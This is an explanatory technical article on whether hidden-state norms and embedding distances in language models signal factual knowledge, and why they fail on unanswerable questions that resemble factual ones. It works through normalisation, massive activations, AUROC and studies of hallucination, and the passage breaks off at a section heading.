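# Hidden-state norm and embedding distance as signals of what a language model knows, and why they fail on unanswerable questions that resemble factual ones

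## What are hidden-state norm and embedding distance, and what counts as knowing?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and it usually produces a fluent answer to a question whether or not its training supplied the facts. Researchers therefore look for signs of missing knowledge in the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes while it processes the question. Two of the signs that take the least computation are the magnitude of those vectors (their norm) and their distance from the vectors of questions that the model can presumably answer (embedding distance). Anyone with access to a model's internals can compute both from one pass over the prompt, before the model starts its reply.

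### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly through attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. In LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 entries, according to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025). A ten-token prompt in a model with thirty layers has three hundred hidden states, so reporting a single one for the prompt means choosing a token and a layer.

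The choice matters because information moves during the pass. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the usual route for a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers gather what the model has learned about Obama at the tokens of his name, middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, and upper layers extract the city. Because the model processes text from left to right, the last token of the name is the first position where the full name is available. At the last token of the prompt, the relation ("was born in the city of") is available too, and the model begins its answer from there. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models converge on an answer, uses the hidden state at that position after every layer.

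*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) instead averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of the prompt. Averaging dilutes the effect of a few words. If two prompts differ only in their final words, every token before the change contributes the same vector to both averages.

### Length and distance

The norm of a vector is its length. The usual version, the L2 norm, squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the root:

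$$\|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Cheang and colleagues compute the norm for each token of the subject's name and then average the results at each layer. Averaging the vectors first can give a different result. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5, so their average norm is 5, but the average of the vectors is (0, 0), which has norm 0. The idea that the norm might track knowledge grew out of research such as *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), which studies out-of-distribution inputs, or inputs unlike the training data.

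Distance takes two vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight line between their end points, or the norm of their difference. Cosine distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

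The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms 5 and 10, and the Euclidean distance between them is 5. Their dot product is 18 + 32 = 50, which equals the product of their norms, so their cosine distance is 0. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have norm 5, but they are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Norm and cosine distance can therefore disagree in either direction. A prompt's vector may be unusually short but point in the same direction as those of familiar prompts, or it may have an ordinary length but point in a different direction.

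A distance also needs a reference point, which is often a centroid, the average of the vectors for a chosen set of examples. Other methods measure to the nearest single example, or use Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the examples are spread. Du averages the vectors of prompts with known answers and treats prompts far from the centroid as suspect. *The Shape of Wisdom* averages the vectors of all the questions to which a model gave the same answer, such as "Argentina", whether or not it was correct. Closeness to that centroid suggests which answer the model will give, but does not by itself show that the answer is true.

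### The model's own embedding or another encoder's

An embedding is one vector that represents a whole text. It can come from the model under test, for instance as the average of its hidden states, or from a separate encoder, a second model that turns texts into vectors. A separate encoder has no access to what the tested model knows. It gives "Who founded this village?" the same vector whichever model will answer, so a model that learned the village's history gets the same score as one whose training data never mentioned the village. The vector reflects only the question itself, including its topic, its wording and how ordinary it looks.

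The question alone is often enough for a respectable result. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained a classifier built on BERT, an early text encoder, to predict from the question alone whether a document contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, it was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always picking the more common label. Asai and Choi then examined 50 examples that both this classifier and a full question-answering system got right. About a third were too vague or were not valid questions, and others contained giveaway phrases such as "which of the following". On SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions people wrote to be confusing, the same method was right only 63% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

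Taking the vector from the tested model is therefore necessary, but it is not enough to show self-knowledge. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used probes, small predictors trained on hidden states, to forecast how accurate a model would be under various image conditions. The probes found a signal for only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. Its own hidden states gave a partial correlation of 0.44 with its accuracy, while those of two other models gave 0.35 and 0.33, a gap well within the margin of error. The probes had little data, so they may have missed information that only the model's own hidden states contain. But a signal is weak evidence of self-knowledge if another model's hidden states carry it nearly as well.

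### Four things called knowing

A claim that a signal shows "what the model knows" can mean at least four things, and a model may know something in one of these senses but not in another.

The weakest sense of knowing is having seen the entity in training. Cheang and colleagues contrast Barack Obama, whom a model's training text mentions constantly, with Brenda Johnston, an obscure name it hardly mentions. A model that has seen an entity often can still answer questions about it incorrectly. In their example, the same learned link between Obama and Chicago produces a right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born.

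Storing the fact is a more specific criterion. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and check whether it can supply the missing piece. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable replies are correct on either of two such tasks. They count it as known only if most replies are correct on each of four questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. A model may answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning.

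If knowing a fact means answering correctly, whether a model knows it depends on how one asks and how often. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a probe to score the candidates from hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. A test based only on the output would classify those facts as unknown.

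Knowing can also mean recognising that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as abstaining when it declines to answer directly, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing doubt or pointing out a fault in the question. This ability can fall while accuracy rises. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct averaged 78% accuracy and abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of the same model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, reached 81% accuracy but abstained on only 46%. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a newer model, GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning, got 94.6% of answerable medical questions right but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of those where that was the correct option. Its instructions had not warned that such questions might occur. Adding a warning raised the rate for an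 older model, GPT-4o, from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%.

### Prompts that have no answer

An unanswerable prompt is a question with no correct answer of the kind it asks for, or no answer that the available information supports. The examples below come from Du; Asai and Choi; *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), a study of false premises; and *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a set of diagnostic prompts.

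| Kind | Example | What is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | The currency of Atlantis | Atlantis does not exist | Du |
| Future event | The capital of France in 2050 | Nobody can know yet | Du |
| Undefined operation | The logarithm of 10 to base 1 | No power of 1 equals 10 | Du |
| False premise | How long has the Sun been transparent? | It is not transparent | *Won't Get Fooled Again* |
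| Unrecorded detail of a famous person | The main topic at Aristotle's first private dinner with Alexander the Great | No record of it | *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* |
| Answer missing from a supplied passage | The DVD release date of *This Is Us*, season 2, from a page that lacks it | The page does not give the date | Asai and Choi |

These prompts differ in how clearly their wording shows that they can't be answered. Anyone who knows the definition of a logarithm can see that the logarithm question is impossible. The question about France is an ordinary geography question with a date attached, and the one about Aristotle joins two of the best-documented names in history, so a measure of familiarity would not flag it. The DVD question has an answer, 11 September 2018, but a model may well know the date and still be right to reply that the page does not contain it.

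These kinds of question overlap. A question about the currency of Atlantis also rests on a false premise, and *Won't Get Fooled Again* counts impossible entities among its false premises. *CREPE* (2022) argues against calling questions with false presuppositions unanswerable, because a reply can state the presupposition and correct it. That is fair as advice on how to reply, but the question about the Sun still asks for a length of time, and no length of time is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broader category that includes matters of taste and questions that lack a needed detail, such as the right dose of a drug for a dog whose weight isn't given.

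A model can also have the facts that make a question bad and still fail to recognise that it is bad. *Won't Get Fooled Again* put false-premise questions to GPT-3 and three other models of its day. All four failed on the examples shown, but they replied correctly when asked directly whether the premise was true. A model has no stored facts about an invented entity, but it may still choose an answer. *Jev in Medicine* included 100 questions about a fictional organ, none of which had a correct medical answer. The model Jev chose a medical answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

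The wording of a prompt can reveal that it is unanswerable, so careful studies use matched pairs, in which an answerable and an unanswerable prompt differ in only one element. Du pairs a prompt about the capital of France with one about the capital of France in 2050. A looser control uses the same sentence templates for both kinds of question. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes this control for the FalseQA collection, which has 4,730 questions, half of them answerable and half with false premises.

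### Meta questions

A meta question asks whether the model knows a fact, such as "Do you know who founded this village?", instead of asking for the fact directly, as in "Who founded this village?" *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) puts both versions to a model in separate contexts, so that its reply to one cannot affect its reply to the other. The paper counts "No" as the correct answer to the meta question when the model gets the direct question wrong. Many meta questions therefore have a true answer, "No, I do not know", even when the model lacks the fact, so they do not belong in the same category as unanswerable questions such as "What is the currency of Atlantis?"

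Usage varies between papers. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks models whether they can answer a question correctly and classifies this as "knowledge boundary". In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), "meta-knowledge" refers to a model's internal ability or inability to recall a fact, not to a question the model is asked. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) contrasts "Meta" with "Direct" measures of linguistic knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) asks about the extent of a model's knowledge, such as whether it knows all the papers on a topic. A model could get this wrong while knowing many of them.

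### Counting ranked pairs

Simple agreement is a poor way to score any of these signals. In the tests by Park and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.68% of direct questions correctly, so answering "Yes" to every meta question would have matched its performance 92.68% of the time. Its actual replies to the meta questions matched less often, 90.71% of the time.

The usual remedy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the claim is that answerable prompts have larger norms, and three answerable prompts have norms of 12, 10 and 7 while two unanswerable ones have norms of 9 and 6. The answerable prompt has the larger norm in five of the six possible pairs, all except 7 against 9, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. An AUROC of 1 is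 a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a similar way. They take pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, and measure the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A detector also needs a cut-off, which AUROC does not supply, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that the detector sorts 83% of prompts correctly.

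The AUROC also depends heavily on which negative cases are included. If we add two strings of random letters with norms of 2 and 1 to the unanswerable group, every answerable prompt has a higher norm than either string. Now 11 of 12 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC rises to 0.92, but the prompt with norm 9, which looks like an ordinary question, still ranks above an answerable one.

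## Why might unfamiliar inputs produce smaller hidden states?

Ranking prompts by norm makes sense only if there is some reason to expect unfamiliar prompts to produce shorter vectors. Katie Kang, Amrith Setlur, Claire Tomlin and Sergey Levine gave such a reason in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Their argument covers neural networks in general, but they tested it mainly on image classifiers. Language models differ from most of those networks in two ways that matter here: they add up the outputs of their layers, and they rescale each vector before using it.

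### How features shrink from layer to layer

A layer in a simple network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative entries into zeros. The matrix preserves or stretches vectors in some directions and shrinks them in others. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the features (the counterpart of hidden states) of training images lay largely in the few directions that the next matrix preserves. The features of unfamiliar images lay partly outside those directions, so they shrank more.

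Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose that every layer keeps the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and leave out the biases for now. Three vectors that start with the same norm then fare very differently:

| Starting vector | Norm at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
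| (0, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The vector (3, 4) loses most of its second entry, which lies outside the preserved direction, so its norm falls to about 3. The vector (0, 5) has no component in that direction, so it shrinks towards zero. If a final layer then adds a bias of 2 to each entry, the result for (5, 0) still depends mostly on the input, while the result for (0, 5) is mostly bias.

Kang and colleagues measured both halves of this account. For the shrinking, they multiplied the features φ by the layer's weights W and compared the average squared norm for unfamiliar inputs with the average for training inputs:

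$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\,\|W\phi\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\,\|W\phi\|^2}$$

To measure the overlap, they computed the share of the squared norm of φ that lies within the top singular directions of W, the directions it stretches most. If (5, 0) stands for the training inputs and (3, 4) for the unfamiliar ones, the first ratio after one layer is 13/25, or 0.52, and the share for (3, 4) is 9/25, or 0.36.

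Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from MNIST by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both quantities fell as the rotation or noise increased. The norm fell consistently in the later layers, and the gap between the original and altered images widened with depth. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects.

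In an earlier paper, *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that an untrained network gives nearly the same features to every input. Training moves features away from this common point, and moves them further for inputs that resemble the training examples, in the sense that the same weight changes affect both. The features of unfamiliar inputs therefore stay near the common point. Huang and colleagues estimated this point from images of random noise and detected unfamiliar inputs by their distance from it. This distance equals the norm only if the common point is zero, so their account predicts small norms in some networks but only clustered features in others.

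### The best guess without an input

Once the features have shrunk, the biases determine most of the output. To find out what the biases produce alone, Kang and colleagues set the features of a late layer to zero and looked at the prediction. It came close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the one prediction that a network should always make if it had to ignore its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

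Here the y's are the N training labels and 𝓛 is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. For a classifier, the solution is the proportion of each label in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant prediction is a 70% chance of a cat.

They tested for this drift with eight training sets: CIFAR10, ImageNet, pictures of household and office objects, two collections of living and non-living things, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. For each one, they trained a small separate classifier to tell the training inputs from a shifted set, and measured how unfamiliar the shifted set was by how well the classifier did. Predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution as that measure rose, under all three loss functions they tried. Networks that predicted their own margin of error predicted a larger one for less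 familiar inputs, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

The drift can make a network abstain more often if abstaining is the best constant choice. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, giving 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more as the images got noisier. Ordinary classifiers, whose training never rewarded abstention, almost never abstained.

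A language model is closer to the ordinary classifier. Its training labels are the next tokens of real text, so its optimal constant solution is the overall frequency of each token. A model that fully reverted to this solution would produce common tokens such as commas and "the", not the wrong founder of a village. A question about an obscure village also consists mostly of common words in a common order, with only the name being unfamiliar. The drift toward the constant solution might weaken the model's preference for any particular founder, but the theory doesn't predict that the model would answer "I don't know".

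The experiments offer little direct evidence about text. The only text data were Amazon reviews, and the network tested on them, DistilBERT, is a small text encoder. To make the shift stronger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews from new users that the network had misclassified. A network may well make low-confidence predictions on reviews it misclassifies, whoever wrote them. The test also examined only the network's predictions, and all the norm measurements come from image networks.

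### What the theorem proves

Kang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case: a two-class problem, inputs with norms of at most 1, ReLU networks without biases, and training in infinitely small steps. They assume that some smaller network can already fit every training example with a margin of 1, meaning that its output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Training a deeper and wider network then leads to weight matrices that are nearly rank one, so each preserves almost nothing outside a single direction. Suppose that, in any one layer, the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average length of at most ε along that direction. The average size of the final output is then at most of the order of

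$$C_0\left(\varepsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the preserved direction because training never adjusted the weights to such inputs, but the theorem does not show this. The bound is also weaker than its description as a collapse in magnitude suggests. Even when ε is zero, the second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, which is the margin assumed for training examples. An intermediate line of the proof contains a tighter term that vanishes with depth, but the final statement replaces it with a looser one. The argument therefore depends more on the measurements than on the theorem.

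### Unfamiliar images with larger norms

The appendix to the same paper reports two exceptions. One is adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. Altered MNIST digits produced features with larger norms than the originals did at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alterations push the features towards the directions that the weights preserve.

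The other exception didn't involve a deliberate attack. In a network that estimated age from photographs, the norm of the features fell when the faces were blurred but rose when they had impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture. The estimated ages rose with the noise too. Kang and colleagues think that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an input can be unlike anything in training and still contain many features that the network responds to.

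The layer also matters. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR10. They found that unfamiliar images had small norms in the second-to-last group of layers but large norms in the last group, where they were hard to tell from familiar images. They therefore chose the layer for each network by cutting training images into nine tiles, shuffling the tiles and finding the layer where this reduced the norm most. In two of the six networks they tried, the best choice was the last group. In another, ResNet50, their method was less effective than rival methods.

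Even at the chosen layer, detection worked much better for some kinds of unfamiliar image than others. For ResNet18, the AUROC was 0.987 for photographs of house numbers but 0.846 for Places365, a set of scenes. Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the scenes being similar in visual complexity to the CIFAR10 pictures, with different subjects but the same basic patterns.

Yu and colleagues give a further reason for the large norms of familiar images. A classifier's score for class i is

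$$v_i = \|W_i\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_i$$

where f is the final feature vector, Wᵢ holds the weights for that class and θᵢ is the angle between them. A longer f widens the gaps between the scores and so makes the prediction more confident. Since training rewards complete confidence on every training image, it pushes the norms of their features up. This explanation depends on the output layer using the raw length of f, and in a language model it doesn't.

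### What normalisation changes

In most language models, according to *DepthBench* (2026), each block adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and works from a rescaled copy. A layer consists of two blocks, one for attention and one, the feed-forward block, that processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule for Llama models as

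$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where F is the block and d the number of entries. The path along which the updates add up is the residual stream. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, √d, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. The model applies the same rescaling before its output layer, so doubling the final hidden state has no effect on the next-token probabilities.

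This interrupts the shrinking in two places. Each block receives a vector of standard length, so a short hidden state does not weaken the next block's input. The last rescaling also restores the length of the final vector, so a short final vector is not enough to make the constants dominate the output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the magnitude of the residual stream as "close to free" in the forward pass, because what a block computes depends far more on the vector's direction than on its size.

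Kang and colleagues found that the trends persisted with layer normalisation in a four-layer network on MNIST and in AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR10. This shows that unfamiliar features can still align poorly with the preserved directions after rescaling. But neither network keeps a running sum of updates, so the result doesn't show that the shortfall builds up over the dozens of blocks in a language model.

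A modified version of the argument could still hold. The rescaled vector for an unfamiliar name may lie partly outside the directions that a block's weights preserve, so the block would add a smaller update. Since the hidden state is a sum of updates, an unfamiliar name could have a hidden state with a smaller norm than a famous one. Researchers who compare the norms of entity representations in Llama and Mistral models are looking for this difference. The theorem does not cover this version of the argument, which also requires the effect of familiarity to be detectable among everything else that affects the sum.

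### Growth with depth, and where length still matters

Layer depth is the largest of those other effects. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared norm grows by about 1 per layer, so the norm after L layers is about √L. That is 2 after 4 layers and 8 after 64. Real updates are neither independent nor equal in length, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the norm also grows rapidly across layers in Llama 3.1 70B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets such growth as a code for depth, because the learned scaling weights inside the normalisation steps also grow and rotate from layer to layer. A norm from layer 20 therefore can't be compared with one from layer 30, whatever the prompts.

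Norms from differently built models can't be compared either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the sum of n updates by √n to stop the sum from growing with n. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the variance of the residual stream builds up less under weight decay (a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero), in models that activate only some of their weights at a time, and with long inputs. If the input-length effect holds for ordinary prompts, then even within one model, a long question could have a smaller norm than a short one because of its length rather than its subject.

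Length still affects the computation because it determines how far an update can turn the hidden state. An update of length 5 at right angles to a hidden state of length 10 turns it by 26.6 degrees, since the tangent of the angle is 5/10. If the hidden state has length 20, the same update turns it by only 14.0 degrees. The block produces the same update in both cases because it works from a rescaled copy. A long hidden state is therefore harder for later layers to redirect, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out. This might mean that the model's answer was fixed early, but a wrong answer would be just as hard to change.

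At the output, a larger norm can even go with less certainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of token, and that instead act through the final normalisation. Suppose that a hidden state is (4, 3, 0), and that the output layer scores token A by multiplying the first normalised entry by 10 and token B by multiplying the second by 10, ignoring the third. The model then gives A a probability of 97% and B 3%. If a neuron adds 12 to the third entry, the norm rises from 5 to 13, the normalisation shrinks the first two entries more, and the probability of A falls to 79%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that such neurons had almost no effect on the output scores in versions of GPT-2 from which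 the normalisation had been removed.

Other researchers have looked at changes between layers instead of the norm at one layer. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) re-examined an earlier score, Chain-of-Embedding, whose inventors had found that hidden states change more in magnitude and less in angle when an answer is correct. In the two models it compared, correct and incorrect statements followed different patterns, and the score barely separated them. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a detector of false answers, discards length by normalising each hidden state to reduce differences in scale between layers, and then measures the cosine distance from one layer to the next.

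### A few tokens with enormous norms

Some hidden states have norms so large that they dominate any average. Massive activations are entries that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude, in a few positions of the vector and for a few tokens. Sun and colleagues found that these activations follow a regular course through the model. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, they appear at block 14 and persist until blocks 70 and 72 add values of the opposite sign. Feed-forward blocks are their main source. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the feed-forward block from the layer where the activations emerge made them fade in the deeper layers.

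Massive activations mostly affect the first token in a text and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and at least 98% produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. A name at the start of a prompt can therefore have an enormous norm whether it is Barack Obama or Brenda Johnston, unless the software inserts a start marker before it.

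If a ten-token prompt has one token with a norm of 1,000 in a middle layer and nine with norms of 20, the average norm is 118. If unfamiliarity reduced the nine smaller norms by a tenth, to 18, the average would fall only to 116.2. Cosine distance is also less informative for high-norm tokens. Their vectors lose most of what distinguished them and point in nearly the same direction whatever the word, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B.

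The size of these activations depends on details of training that have little to do with how good the model is. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 7 billion parameters and recorded the largest activation alongside the perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text (lower is better):

| Version | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 10.1 |
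| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |

The version that had trained on twice as much text predicted best, and its largest activation was less than half the baseline's.

The pattern fits the theory in one respect. The few tokens that did not produce massive activations in first position were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their initial vectors had stayed close to their values before training, probably because training seldom updated them. This is much like what Huang and colleagues described for unfamiliar images, but it concerns characters that hardly ever appeared in training. The names of obscure people and villages usually consist of ordinary word pieces that appeared very often.

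### Word frequency and the length of word vectors

Research on word vectors raises a more basic doubt about whether familiar things have long vectors. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) builds on a theoretical result that common words have longer vectors, with the squared norm rising in proportion to the logarithm of a word's frequency, and extends it to the separate senses of a word. But *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a study of BERT which found that the norm falls as frequency rises. The first result applies to fixed vectors, one for each word or sense, whereas BERT computes a new vector for every context.

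Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, suggest that length tracks something other than frequency. They studied skip-gram vectors, which come from training a small model to predict the words that appear near a given word. For each word w, they measured how far the distribution of its neighbours w′ departs from the overall frequencies of words:

$$\text{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w' \mid w)}{p(w')}$$

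The value is 0.04 for "the", which can appear next to almost anything, and highest for "rajonas" (11.31), which appears in very few contexts. Among words that occur more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between the squared norm and this value explained 83% of the variation.

Rare words tend to score higher, which Oyama and colleagues attribute partly to the words' meaning but largely to chance. A word that occurs only a few times has few neighbours, so its contexts look specialised even in a text whose words have been shuffled at random. Correcting for this made the norm much better at distinguishing proper nouns from verbs, raising the AUROC from 0.656 to 0.842. Proper nouns had the longer vectors.

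The optimal constant solution for next-token prediction is also the overall frequency of words, so both accounts link short vectors to predictions close to those frequencies. In Kang and colleagues' account, unfamiliar inputs have short vectors, but among skip-gram vectors the short ones belong to the most familiar words, such as "the". A vector's length reflects how specific a prediction the word supports.

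Oyama and colleagues found roughly the same relationship in Llama 2, where they measured the length of the output layer's input vectors from a reference vector instead of from zero. This length is related to how far the model's prediction is from the overall frequencies, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a model names a village's founder with near certainty, its prediction is about as far from those frequencies when the name is wrong as when it is right, provided the two names are equally common.

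## Does a large norm mean that the model knows the fact?

A large norm at a person's name seems to mean that the person appeared often in the model's training data, but it does not distinguish right answers about the person from wrong ones. The most direct evidence comes from Cheang and colleagues, who sorted the wrong answers of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, by how much each answer depended on the name, and then measured the norms at the names.

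### Two sources of wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in a fixed form, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They chose these relations because the answers are unique, easy to check and hard to guess from the name alone. The model always gave its most likely continuation. A program searched each reply for Wikidata's answer, and a second language model judged the replies without a match.

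For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again but blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it. They then compared the next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P\log\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q\log\frac{Q}{M}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they differ more. If the model would have named "John" as the father whoever the person was, blocking the name changes little. Cheang and colleagues call such an answer an unassociated hallucination. If blocking the name changes the prediction more than it does for correct answers on average, they call the answer an associated hallucination.

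| Model | Right answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

They illustrate an associated hallucination with the learned link between Barack Obama and Chicago. A model may complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and they count the first answer as right and the second as wrong. (Obama taught in Chicago and took his degrees elsewhere, but other pairs of relations would make the same point.) The example is not from their data, which has no questions about cities.

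A measurement at the name can't catch this kind of error. The two prompts are identical up to the end of "Obama", and later words can't affect earlier hidden states, so the norms at the name are identical too. Any signal that distinguishes the right "Chicago" from the wrong one has to appear later in the prompt.

### A gap of 5% in the averages

At each layer, Cheang and colleagues divided the average norm for each kind of hallucination by the average for right answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the ratio for associated hallucinations stayed close to 1 throughout. The ratio for unassociated hallucinations was below 1 in nearly all layers and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. Mistral showed a similar pattern, and its gap was clearest in the earlier layers. The name comes late in all of these prompts, so the very large norms at the first token of a text should not distort the comparison.

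They also tested the explanation based on shrinking features. At the layer with the largest norm gap, they measured how much of a feed-forward block's internal vector lay in the directions that the block's last matrix stretches most. The share was clearly lower for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones in both models. This supports the idea that unfamiliar names align poorly with the weights, at least at that layer.

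A ratio of averages does not tell us how well the norm sorts individual names, because that depends on how much norms vary within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that the average norm is 100 for right answers and 95 for unassociated hallucinations:

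| Standard deviation within each group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.57 |

The same 5% gap could make the norm an excellent detector or a nearly useless one, depending on how much the norms vary within each group. Cheang and colleagues report the averages but not this spread. The steadiness of the gap across layers doesn't show how much the groups overlap either. With thousands of names in each group, a gap of 5 would be about twelve times its standard error even if the standard deviation were 20, so the averages would differ reliably while the norms of individual names overlapped almost completely.

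Part of the gap could also come from how the model splits names into tokens. The average covers every token in the name, including the early ones, which the model processes before it reaches the end of the name. If obscure names have more tokens than famous ones, their average norm could differ for that reason alone.

### Famous names and well-documented facts

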